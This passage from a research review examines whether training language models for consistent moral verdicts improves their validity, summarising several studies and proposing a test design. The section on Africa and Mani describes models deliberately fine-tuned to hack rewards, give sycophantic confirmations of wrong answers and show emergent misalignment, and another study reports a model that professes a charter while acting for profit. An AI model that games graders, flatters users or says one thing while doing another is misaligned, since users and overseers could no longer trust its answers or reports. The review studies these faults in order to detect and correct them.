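2. It compares all 28 pairs of answers for argument quality, in both orders.
3. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A statistical model converts the results into a strength for each answer, and training makes the stronger answers more probable.

The statistical model assumes that answer i beats answer j with probability

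exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are their strengths and ν, which is greater than 1, leaves room for ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and they tie 20% of the time. The reward is the strength minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers. Training adjusted only the visible answer and not the reasoning before it, a choice called masked thinking.

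The reward did not compare the model's verdicts on two versions of a case, so any gain in consistency was a side effect. The team tested for such a gain by reversing the order of the options in moral scenarios. They also used the narrator test from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a conflict once from each side and counts how often the model clears both narrators. The table shows results for the model before and after training, and for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt. Lower is better in every row except the last.

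| Test | Untrained | Trained | Four targeted examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips with option order, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Verdict flips with option order, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Clears both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

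Training more than halved the flips on ambiguous scenarios. The model sided with narrators about as often as before and accepted users' framing slightly more often. Its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.5 to 4.8 points).

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistency is not validity, and they count the last three rows as measures of validity. But the narrator test compares two of the model's own verdicts, so it is better described as a harder test of consistency. The gain in consistency when the options were reordered did not extend to a change of narrator.

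The other two rows do use an outside standard, but each has a weakness. The trained model scored whether its own replies accepted the user's framing. It flagged 5.2% of the replies from before training, while a larger Gemma model flagged 54.3% of the same replies. The rate rose after training under both scorers, so the direction is probably right, but the size of the increase is unknown. Choosing the moral of a fable tests the ability to read allegory at least as much as the ability to judge conduct. The experiment is good evidence that order flips can halve without any visible gain in validity, and weaker evidence that validity got worse.

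The flips that disappeared amount to 7.7% of the ambiguous scenarios, so resolving them couldn't have raised accuracy much. By the formula for conflicting pairs, it could have changed accuracy by about four points at most.

### Decisive answers and borrowed premises

The clearest effect of training was on how the model spoke. "Must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation, while "because" and "even if" became rarer. The share of replies that hedged or gave only indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the team measured. Because the shift occurred under all five frameworks, the model seems to have learned a way of speaking rather than a moral theory.

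De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that this explains the pattern in the table. A model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them, and the easiest premises to use are those the user has already supplied. If the employee in the ladder case writes that her colleague "obviously wanted someone to know", a decisive model can accept that claim and answer "permissible". The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether framing acceptance and decisiveness rise together during training.

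The four-example prompts fit the same explanation. They made the untrained model more consistent on ambiguous scenarios than training did, and even randomly chosen examples cut flips to 4.3%. However, random examples also led it to accept the user's framing in 81.4% of replies. Targeted examples, which showed how to resist sycophancy, reduced the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both narrators to 26.8%, the study's largest improvement on that test, without any training. But the team used different targeted examples for the scenarios and the advice posts, so no single prompt achieved both the 2.1% and the 26.8%.

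Some of the added consistency from examples may come from the model answering "irresolvable" more often. Of 587 clear scenarios, it called 5 irresolvable without examples, 32 with targeted examples, and 103 with random examples. Answering "irresolvable" in both orders is consistent, but it is wrong when the scenario has an obvious answer.

Two variants of the training each changed one design choice. One also trained the reasoning before the answer, and the other replaced the novels with machine-written dilemmas. Both kept the main version's gain on option order to within about a point. Both cleared the two narrators more often than the main version, by 3.7 and 4.6 points, and slightly more often than the untrained model. Training the reasoning recovered about two of the three points lost on fables but raised framing acceptance by another 5.8 points. The team ran each setup only once, so differences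 this small could be due to chance in training.

Training made the model more consistent on moral scenarios but less consistent when judging arguments. Across 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it changed its preference with the order of the arguments in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. On the pairs where order didn't affect its preference either before or after training, its agreement with human raters stayed at about 82%. A developer who tested only one of these tasks would have missed the opposite change on the other.

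These results come from one small model, trained on English translations and originals of four nineteenth-century novels. The confidence intervals cover variation between test items but not between training runs, although order flips differed from the other measures in the same way in all three runs. No person rated the trained model's arguments. Because the model always judged itself, the experiment can't show whether an independent judge would have trained it better.

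### Training models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani studied consistency training on models with known faults. They first fine-tuned ordinary models to misbehave in one of four ways, so that they could measure a fault they had planted. They made 108 of these faulty models from seven starting models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

*Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice. The *spurious correlation* was that the model learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance. For *sycophancy*, the models were given about 20 examples of a model confirming a user's correct answer to an arithmetic problem. They then confirmed wrong answers 78% of the time on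 average.

They then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion weights. The last row is a control that doesn't compare or select answers.

| Method | Training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Most probable of three sampled answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
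| Diverse decoding | Best of three answers produced in different ways, as ranked by another model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Answer that agrees across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | Model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Answer with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Output on the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
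| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |
| Control | One answer, choosing the most probable word at each step | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani relied mainly on the share of runs in which a fault became less common. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, while sycophancy fell in only 25%. Spurious correlations fell in half, as they would if training had no systematic effect. (The paper counts 602 runs, but these shares cover 682, apparently because the smaller total counts the BCT and ACT runs as one set of 80 instead of two.)

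The large reductions from BCT and ACT may reflect damage to the models, which may have lost the ability to exploit a grader along with the ability to answer exam questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, the models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT. They averaged about 52% after the other five methods, though a breakdown of the same runs by starting model implies only about 33%, so the capability figures are not very reliable. Irpan and colleagues found no such damage from BCT, which suggests that some of the settings here were too harsh.

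Consistency training could also introduce one fault while removing another. The deliberately misaligned models almost never complied with the harmful requests in a separate benchmark, scoring 0.003 on average, where higher scores mean more compliance. After consistency training, the average was 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

None of the planted faults was a wrong moral verdict, and the sycophancy test used questions about greatest common divisors. The result matters for moral cases mainly because a model can keep siding with the user across many changes of wording. If it clears the employee in every version of the ladder case because she is the one asking, training it to give consistent verdicts across those versions won't correct the bias.

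### When selection makes a fault more common

Several of these methods generate a few candidate answers, score them and train on the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. Africa and Mani prove that if η never falls as the score rises, the highest-scoring answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a single random answer, and the risk grows or stays level as the number of candidates k increases. If η never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

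The proof takes two steps. The highest of k independent scores is below any threshold t only if all k scores are, so

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(score ≤ t)ᵏ ≤ P(score ≤ t).

Selection therefore shifts the scores upward. The winner's probability of being faulty is the average of η over these higher scores. If η never falls as the score rises, this average is at least as high as the average over ordinary scores.

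Suppose the model is highly confident in half of its answers to the ladder case, and 60% of those answers are wrong, compared with 40% of the rest. A single answer is wrong 50% of the time. The most confident of three answers comes from the high-confidence half unless all three come from the other half, which has probability ⅛. The selected answer is therefore wrong ⅞ × 60% + ⅛ × 40% = 57.5% of the time. With 16 candidates, the error rate is almost exactly 60%. Selection cannot raise the error rate of the training answers above the highest value of η.

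Africa and Mani used that limit to test their own theory. In most of their experiments, the chance of a fault varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection could have changed the training answers only slightly. Yet some faults became far more or less common. On one model trained to hack rewards, they varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. With one candidate, and therefore no selection, training reduced reward hacking by 15% to 22%. Adding candidates usually made the reduction smaller.

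They conclude that the main cause is a *distributional shift*, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally produce, whichever candidate is selected. The control supports this. Fine-tuning on one unselected answer per prompt made reward hacking less common in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment less common in 80%, about as often as the more elaborate methods did. But they define the shift mathematically and don't report measuring it. The evidence mostly rules out selection, which leaves the shift as the most likely remaining explanation.

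Sycophancy seems to need a different explanation. It barely changed on average in the control but rose under most methods that selected or revised answers, so Africa and Mani attribute part of the increase to selection. That is hard to reconcile with their own theory, since the score made little difference to the chance of a sycophantic answer either. The theorem doesn't cover methods that revise a draft or compare formats, but it does cover self-confidence, which raised sycophancy by 4.2 points. Self-confidence sampled its candidates at a higher temperature than the control, which may explain some of the difference between them. It's also unclear whether the control was harmless, since sycophancy fell in only 6 of its 20 runs.

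Africa and Mani also propose that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. On this account, reward hacking is brittle because it takes many forms, and sycophancy is coherent because sycophantic replies follow a fixed template of praise and agreement. Answers from an 8-billion-weight and a 70-billion-weight model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy, but this measures disagreement between two models, not one model's inconsistency across wordings. Contrary to the proposal, reward hacking also rose in all ten runs of the 70-billion-weight models, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit graders more coherently. If so, developers can't assume that a fault that is brittle in a small model will also be brittle in a large one.

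### Two opposite results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani found that both methods made models more sycophantic, although only the increase with ACT was statistically significant. The two studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary chat models, which usually answer well when the user expresses no opinion, so copying those answers taught good behaviour. Africa and Mani say their models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to prompts without a user opinion were often sycophantic.

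This probably explains part of the difference. Across the five methods that generate training answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the version already trained to be a helpful assistant. A developer who starts from an assistant-trained model therefore faces a much lower risk than the averages in the table suggest.

But the explanation fits BCT and ACT less well. In Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The user doesn't propose an answer, so the reply can't be sycophantic in the ordinary sense. The model may have learned an affirming style that carried over to plain questions, or the loss of capability after BCT and ACT may have made it worse at spotting wrong arithmetic. Testing the same training settings on ordinary and sycophantic versions of one model would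 distinguish these possibilities.

Irpan and colleagues also filtered their jailbreak data to keep only questions on which the model already behaved safely. A similar filter for moral cases needs evidence from outside the model.

### Evidence of validity when people disagree

Few moral cases have an answer that everyone accepts, but a developer can still look for mistakes that people with very different moral views would recognise.

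*Consensus cases* are the most direct source. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On three measures of how much a reply protects the user's self-image, eleven models scored an average of 46 percentage points higher than the human commenters. If a model often excuses conduct that nearly everyone condemns, that is good reason to doubt its judgment, but agreement on obvious cases is weak evidence of good judgment on hard ones. The crowd can also be wrong, which was Talat and colleagues' objection to learning ethics from majorities.

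*Narrator swaps* don't require agreement about which side is right. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the narrator and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. The models had to judge each narrator either at fault or not at fault, and on average they cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. Cheng and colleagues designed the test to separate sycophancy from unusual values. Someone with unpopular views might side with the wrong party, but would do so no matter who told the story.

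With only two answers available, however, the test also penalizes leniency. In the ladder case, the employee could ask whether she was wrong to tell the supervisor, and her colleague could ask whether he was wrong to be angry about it. A reasonable person might clear both. A model that ignored the stories and cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both in 49% of conflicts, about the rate Cheng and colleagues observed. Asking about the same person after each account would be better. If the model clears the employee when she tells the story but blames her when her colleague tells it, leniency can't explain the difference.

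The retellings add errors. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) audited the swapped posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used 1,391 of these pairs, so their rates of about 45% are probably too high as well. Their comparison of the model before and after training should be less affected, because both measurements use the same faulty pairs.

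*False premises* can test whether a verdict has any basis. Cheng and colleagues gave models 3,777 statements that assumed something doubtful, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time. But accepting a premise isn't always a mistake. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents accepted the user's framing 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the models. A moral test would be clearer if the case contradicted the premise. For example, the employee could claim that her colleague had agreed to the disclosure, right after quoting his request for secrecy. Both utilitarians and Kantians should object to a verdict that relies on his consent.

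The method used to judge whether a reply challenged the premise can change the result greatly, as the gap between 5.2% and 54.3% shows. Cheng and colleagues checked their automatic scorers against three expert annotators on 450 examples and found at least 83% agreement on each measure. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had no such check for theirs.

Even a scorer that matches annotators can reward the wrong thing. *FIGS* (2026) describes replies written to minimise ELEPHANT's scores for validation, indirectness and acceptance of framing. These cold replies passed the benchmark, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the right amount of validation. A developer who trained against the three scores could produce a model that is curt with everyone, including people who are right.

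Human review can catch what the automatic tests miss, especially if reviewers examine the reasons as well as the verdict. Reviewers who disagree about the ladder case could still agree that an answer overlooked the promise, invented a fact or ignored the danger. They can therefore judge a verdict well founded even if they disagree with it. Reviewers should not know which answers come from the trained model.

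Automatic judges are a poor replacement for this. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared Gemma-4 4B with human ratings of argument quality. The model's stable preferences matched people's 93% of the time when people strongly preferred one argument, but only 55% of the time when they were nearly evenly divided. The judge is therefore least informative on the contested cases where a developer most needs help. But human ratings are biased toward the fluent, confident prose that this kind of training produces.

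These sources of evidence can also disagree. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Developers who want evidence of validity should choose tests that match the intended use and report each result separately, because an average would hide such reversals.

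### What a conflict still reveals

Consistency is still worth measuring. If a model calls one of two equivalent versions of a case "permissible" and the other "wrong", at least one verdict is mistaken, and we can tell this without knowing which. Moral philosophers call the underlying requirement *universalizability*: a judgment about one case commits a person to the same judgment about every case that is alike in the relevant respects. Nokhiz and colleagues draw a related distinction between applying a moral framework coherently and choosing the right one. People who will never agree on which framework is right can still check whether a model applies one coherently.

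This gives a minimum error rate. If each conflicting pair contains at least one mistake, then

share of wrong verdicts ≥ flip rate / 2.

In the opening example, a flip rate of 20% means that at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong. The true figure is 30%, because the test doesn't detect the 20 pairs in which both verdicts are wrong. Once training has resolved every conflict, the flip rate is zero and no longer shows that any verdicts are wrong, though between 20% and 40% of them still are. Consistency training removes evidence of errors whether or not it corrects them, which is a good reason to record the conflicts before training.

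Three conditions can fail. The versions may not be equivalent, as with the swapped posts that lost important details. The case may have no correct verdict, and then the conflict shows only that the model was too confident in giving one. The two verdicts may also be compatible, so clearing both narrators proves less than clearing and blaming the same person. When the verdicts do exclude each other, a change of narrator is particularly revealing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* calls moral sycophancy the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favouring both opponents requires inconsistent judgments.

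Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts flip most often in ambiguous cases, so conflicts also show where to focus human effort. Reviewers can separate cases with a defensible verdict, which can serve as a training target, from cases that are truly open, which the model should learn to describe as open. If developers let the training method settle these cases instead, they accept whatever value of q it produces.

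Reviewing only the conflicts would raise accuracy in the opening example from 70% to 80% at best. The remaining errors are in the 80 agreeing pairs, a quarter of which are wrong, and the only way to find them is to review some of those pairs too. In a larger collection with the same proportions, a random sample of 100 agreeing pairs would estimate the share that are wrong to within about 8.5 percentage points.

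## Testing whether gains reach unseen kinds of cases

A developer can train on a few thousand pairs, but users will bring cases that differ from all of them. A lower flip rate on cases that closely resemble the training set is weak evidence that the model will be consistent on other cases, so a test is more informative when its cases differ more from the training cases.

### Five levels of test

Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same verdict on the original and reordered versions of the ladder case, and does the same with many other workplace stories in which someone reveals a secret. The developer could then test the model at five levels.

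| Level | What is new | Test pair | What matching verdicts would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wording | Fresh paraphrases of the ladder case | The model recognises a case from training and may have memorised its verdict |
| 2 | Case | A student tells the coach about a teammate's heart condition, in two sentence orders | It ignores sentence order in similar stories |
| 3 | Kind of change | The teammate case, told by the student and by an onlooker | It ignores a change of presentation that was absent from training |
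| 4 | Case structure | A health form will inform the supervisor unless the employee withdraws it, in two sentence orders | Its consistency doesn't depend on one familiar type of conflict |
| 5 | Domain | An accountant tells a client's daughter that he is about to put his savings into a fraud, in two sentence orders | It applies the principle consistently where the topic and vocabulary are unfamiliar |

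*Case structure* is the pattern of morally relevant features in a case, as distinct from its topic and wording. The health form case changes the structure because the disclosure now happens unless the employee acts to prevent it. The accountant's case has the same structure as the ladder case, provided the client spoke in confidence, but the harm is a financial loss instead of a fall. A model could succeed on the accountant's case and fail on the health form case, so success at level 5 doesn't guarantee success at level 4.

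Each level also needs contrast pairs, such as an accountant who tells the daughter because he wants her business.

Most of the gains in earlier sections are at level 2, and the results at level 3 are mixed. Chua and colleagues found that training on one type of hint reduced the effect of other hints but not the effect of option order. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that making verdicts steadier under reordering did not make them steadier when the narrator changed. Chain of guidance improved agreement on new collections of questions, but those questions were factual. Gautam and colleagues found that training against one failure could worsen another.

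### How near-duplicates get into the test set

A careless split of the data can turn a level 2 test into a level 1 test. Suppose each case has four versions and the developer assigns each version to the training set with probability 80%. The chance that at least one of a test version's three siblings is in the training set is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

Keeping all versions of a case on the same side of the split prevents this. *Before the Choice* (2026) does so with small artificial worlds, each with 16 variants that rename items, swap answer letters or reorder rules. For moral cases, the group kept together should also include the contrast versions and any other cases that a language model wrote from the same example.

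Even a split by family may not show whether gains reach new kinds of cases if all the families come from one collection. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of 125 reasoning puzzles, half of the MuSR benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on the original puzzles, and by as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed between 28% and 30%. The model seems to have learned to solve MuSR puzzles rather than to reason about mysteries in general.

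The detective puzzles were a weak control, since guessing would score about 24% and they may have been too hard for the model to show improvement. In another experiment, training on rewritten programming tasks did raise the score on a related benchmark, from 55% to 67%. So gains can extend beyond the benchmark used for training, but testing on a held-out half of that benchmark can't show whether they have. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control benchmark from the same domain, on which the model already scores well above chance.

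Standard filters won't solve the problem either. The best one that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 6.5% of the programming duplicates they had found, because most filters match shared strings of text. Such a filter would be unlikely to flag the ladder case and the teammate case as duplicates, even though they have the same plot.

### MoralReason

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a model to follow an ethical framework and reported that it applied the framework to unseen scenarios. They used the same 680 ambiguous two-option scenarios that Zhou and colleagues used to measure option-order bias. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each scenario under utilitarianism, duty-based ethics (deontology) and virtue ethics, and used its choices as labels. The three frameworks led to different choices in 171 scenarios. An and Du used the first 119 for training and the last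 50 for testing.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. After a round of fine-tuning that taught it to write out its reasoning, An and Du trained a separate copy for each framework with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each scenario, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more probable. The reward was

R = R_verdict + min(0.3k, 2),

where k is the number of the framework's listed keywords that appear in the reasoning. R_verdict is +3 if the chosen action matches the framework's label, −1 if it doesn't and −3 if the choice is unclear.

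An answer with the wrong verdict and seven keywords earns −1 + 2 = 1, while one with the right verdict and no keywords earns 3, so keywords can't make up for a wrong verdict. But if all four answers reach the same verdict, only their keywords affect which ones training favors.

The test prompt named no framework. An and Du calculated s_f, the share of framework f's labels that the model's choices matched, and converted the three shares into alignment scores that add up to 1:

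score_f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ_g exp(s_g/τ).

| Model | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on duty-based labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics produced no gain. Its score fell during training, so the best result was the starting value of 0.586.

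The formula magnifies small differences when τ is small, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model matched 96% of the utilitarian labels. An and Du don't state τ, but it must be below about 0.24 for a score of 0.964 to be possible. A value of 0.1, the temperature they used to sample test answers, fits well. With that value, the model would get the three scores in the utilitarian row if it matched 21 more of the 50 utilitarian labels than duty-based labels, and 19 more than virtue labels. If τ were 1, the same answers would raise the utilitarian score from 0.32 to 0.43, a gain of 0.11 instead of 0.757.

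An and Du suggest that training on virtue ethics failed because the model already favoured it, with a starting score of 0.586 against 0.207 for each of the others. At τ = 0.1, that gap corresponds to a lead of about five scenarios out of 50, which could easily be chance and would leave plenty of room to improve.

An and Du also chose the best checkpoint for each framework by its score on the test scenarios. This didn't raise the utilitarian model's score, because that model peaked at the last of 150 steps. The duty-based model peaked at step 75 and then declined, so its score of 0.657 is partly due to this selection. Choosing the checkpoint on a third set of scenarios and using the test set only once would give a fair estimate.

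The order of the options may be a bigger problem. Across all 680 scenarios, the duty-based label was the first action in 74.7% and the utilitarian label in 58.5%. The frameworks disagree only on the 171 disputed scenarios, so the whole difference, about 110 scenarios, must come from them. If the options kept their original order, as they do in the prompt An and Du print, a model that always chose the second option would get a utilitarian score of about 0.99 on the disputed scenarios at τ = 0.1. Always choosing the first would give a duty-based score of about 0.78. Both are higher than the trained models' scores on the 50 test scenarios. This doesn't show that the models learned such a shortcut, and the duty-based model's other two scores don't fit that explanation. Testing each scenario in both orders would show whether the models relied on option order.

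An and Du call the test scenarios "out-of-distribution", but their definition requires only that the training and test sets don't overlap. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, wrote 100 of the scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten rules such as "do not kill", and then had a language model write more by showing it five examples at a time. They list a lack of diversity among the limitations of the resulting scenarios. A test scenario may therefore closely resemble some in the training set.

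MoralReason is at best a level 2 test, and it measures agreement with Claude's labels rather than consistency, since each scenario appears in only one wording. It shows that reinforcement learning on 119 scenarios can substantially change a small model's choices on similar scenarios, but not whether the utilitarian model would give the original and third-person ladder cases the same verdict.

### A diagnosis of poor generalization

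*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why moral fine-tuning might not generalize far beyond its training set. Language models learn what words mean largely from the words that appear around them, so they represent texts with similar wording in similar ways. But moral categories often don't match similarities in wording. For example, annotators filed both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" under respect for authority, though the two texts have almost nothing in common. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the *pragmatic dilemma* and predict that a fine-tuned model will judge a new case well only if it has learned from a very similar one.

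After training on 7,500 examples to name the moral value at stake in a situation, BERT was much more accurate on those examples than on new ones. The gap was small when the same model classified film reviews as positive or negative. More training data steadily improved the review classifier but did little or nothing for the moral one.

They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to write moral judgments and rules of thumb, and examined which training examples the models relied on:

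1. For each test case, they drew a random sample of training cases.
2. They scored each training case by the similarity of its internal representation to that of the test case, multiplied by how well the model had learned its answer.
3. They split the sample into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half.
4. They checked whether the model considered the answers from the high-scoring half more probable for the test case.

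It did for 91% to 99.8% of test cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Having the model name the moral value before judging improved the results and made the model less dependent on close matches. But the training cases it relied on were mostly no more likely to involve the same moral value as the test case, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvement still came from similarity of language.

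The diagnosis is plausible, but these experiments only partly support it. A model that had fully learned a principle would also represent the ladder and accountant cases similarly and give them similar answers, so the 91% to 99.8% fits both explanations. The check on moral values has a similar weakness. The model generalized well in the film-review task even though only about half of the influential training examples had the same label as the test example, so a low share doesn't imply poor generalization.

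Liu and colleagues also argue that the moral task wasn't simply too hard, because training accuracy approached 100% in some settings, but a network can memorise even arbitrary labels. Annotators probably disagree more about which moral value a situation involves than about whether a review is favourable, and that disagreement alone would limit accuracy on new cases. The training gap is a good reason to test levels 3 to 5 separately, but it doesn't prove that training can't reach them.

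### Acts, omissions and changes of role

A level 4 test needs pairs whose structure was absent from training. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, provide 218 pairs that reverse what happens if nobody acts. In the ladder case, the pair would look like this:

| Frame | If the employee does nothing | Question | Result of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The supervisor never hears of the fainting spells | Will you tell the supervisor? | The secret is safe |
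| Omission | A health form will inform the supervisor | Will you withdraw the form? | The supervisor finds out |

A model that judges by the outcome should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Answering "no" to both indicates *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing regardless of the outcome, and answering "yes" to both indicates action bias.

Across eight models, omission bias ranged from 6.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. But Gemini also had the most action bias, at 22.7%, so 71.0% of its pairs were consistent. Llama 3.1 70B had more omission bias than Gemini, at 11.0%, but 84.4% of its pairs were consistent, so a developer choosing between the two on omission bias alone would pick the less consistent model.

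These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Omission bias averaged about 30% on those scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios. They also tried four changes to the prompt. Asking for a moral principle before the answer reduced omission bias on average but increased action bias, while asking the model to imagine the opposite frame increased omission bias. They didn't test training, which they name as the next step.

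Answering "no" to both questions in a pair can be consistent. An employee who promised to keep quiet may think she must not tell the supervisor, yet feel no duty to withdraw a form her colleague filled in himself. Many duty-based theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Reviewers would need to decide whether the difference matters in each pair before counting a double "no" as a failure. Because these pairs come from the same 680 scenarios as MoralReason, they can't reliably show whether a model trained on that dataset handles unseen kinds of cases.

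Researchers can also hold out changes in the model's role from training and test on them. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's judgment as an observer with its choice when it is the agent in the same situation. For example, a model might judge that an employee should keep a secret, but reveal the secret when it runs the company's messaging system. The test needs no answer key because it uses the model's judgment as an observer as the reference.

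### Other domains and other principles

Even before any training for consistency, a model's good behaviour in one domain seems to be a poor guide to how it behaves in another. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of three tasks: responding to a chemical leak, advising a confused elderly customer on an upgrade, and answering questions about a financial firm's data policy. They scored the models from 0 to 1 by combining four measures, including stability under paraphrase and the ability to follow a clear instruction that resolves the dilemma. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data policy. In the worst case, the rate at which a model chose an action varied by 99 percentage points across five paraphrases of the same scenario.

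Three scenarios are too few to say how often this happens, and they differ in the duties involved as well as in domain. But the results make it risky to assume that a gain on cases about workplace secrets will extend to cases about financial ones.

Principles that a developer describes but never demonstrates also transfer weakly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a seven-rule charter for a fictional shipping business, then fine-tuned them on examples of only five rules. The models followed those five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated text instead of the charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%.

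In another of their experiments, the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both following the charter and pursuing profit, and the model followed the charter in 90% of later conflicts between the two. Changing 2% of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13%, yet the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A test of generalization therefore has to check the model's verdicts on cases, not only whether it says it accepts the principle about confidences.

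Training examples also often support two lessons at once. If every permissible disclosure in the training set is in the first person and every wrongful one is in the third, a model could learn to judge by motive or by pronoun. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this ambiguity. They showed nine models up to 40 choices by a user who always preferred, say, justice in formal language to loyalty in informal language. Then they swapped the styles and asked the models whether the user would prefer justice in informal language or loyalty in formal language.

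The models followed the value only 30% of the time, so they mostly followed style. The examples fit either reading, so this isn't strictly an error. The models learned from the prompt, with no change to their weights, but the design would work equally well after fine-tuning. A developer could pair motive with narrator in training and then test the combinations that training left out.

### A test design

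A study of a consistency method could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Group the cases into families, and divide the families among training, validation and test sets.
2. Keep at least one whole kind of change, one case structure and one domain out of both training and validation.
3. Train one model with the method and a control model on the same cases without it.
4. Choose checkpoints and settings on the validation set only.
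5. Test equivalent and contrast pairs at every level, with the options in both orders, and report each level separately.
6. Repeat the training from different random starting points.

A developer could divide the changes in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites into four kinds: surface edits, point of view, added commentary and prompt format. The developer would train on three kinds and test on the fourth, repeating this until each kind has been held out once. Running the method and the control five times each for every held-out kind takes 40 training runs, which is practical for a small model. Added commentary needs a further check, because a narrator's attitude can matter morally.

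Besides contrast pairs, Libert and colleagues offer a test of responsiveness that doesn't require agreement on the verdict. They raise the stakes in five steps and check that the model doesn't change its verdict and then change it back. In the ladder case, a model may switch from "wrong" to "permissible" as the ladder gets higher, but it shouldn't return to "wrong" at the top. They advise against using their scores as a training reward until someone has tested whether doing so makes models rigid.

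Researchers should also fix their choices in advance. *Principled Under Pressure* registered its set of models before any scenarios were written, and recorded every later decision with a date. The same practice would have prevented MoralReason from choosing its checkpoint based on test scores.

### How many cases and how many runs

The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n independent cases is approximately

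1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 cases, as in MoralReason's test set, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 250 cases. The formula doesn't work for rates near zero. For a model with no flips in 50 pairs, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which Lee and colleagues use, puts the upper limit on the flip rate at about 7%.

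Comparing two rates takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

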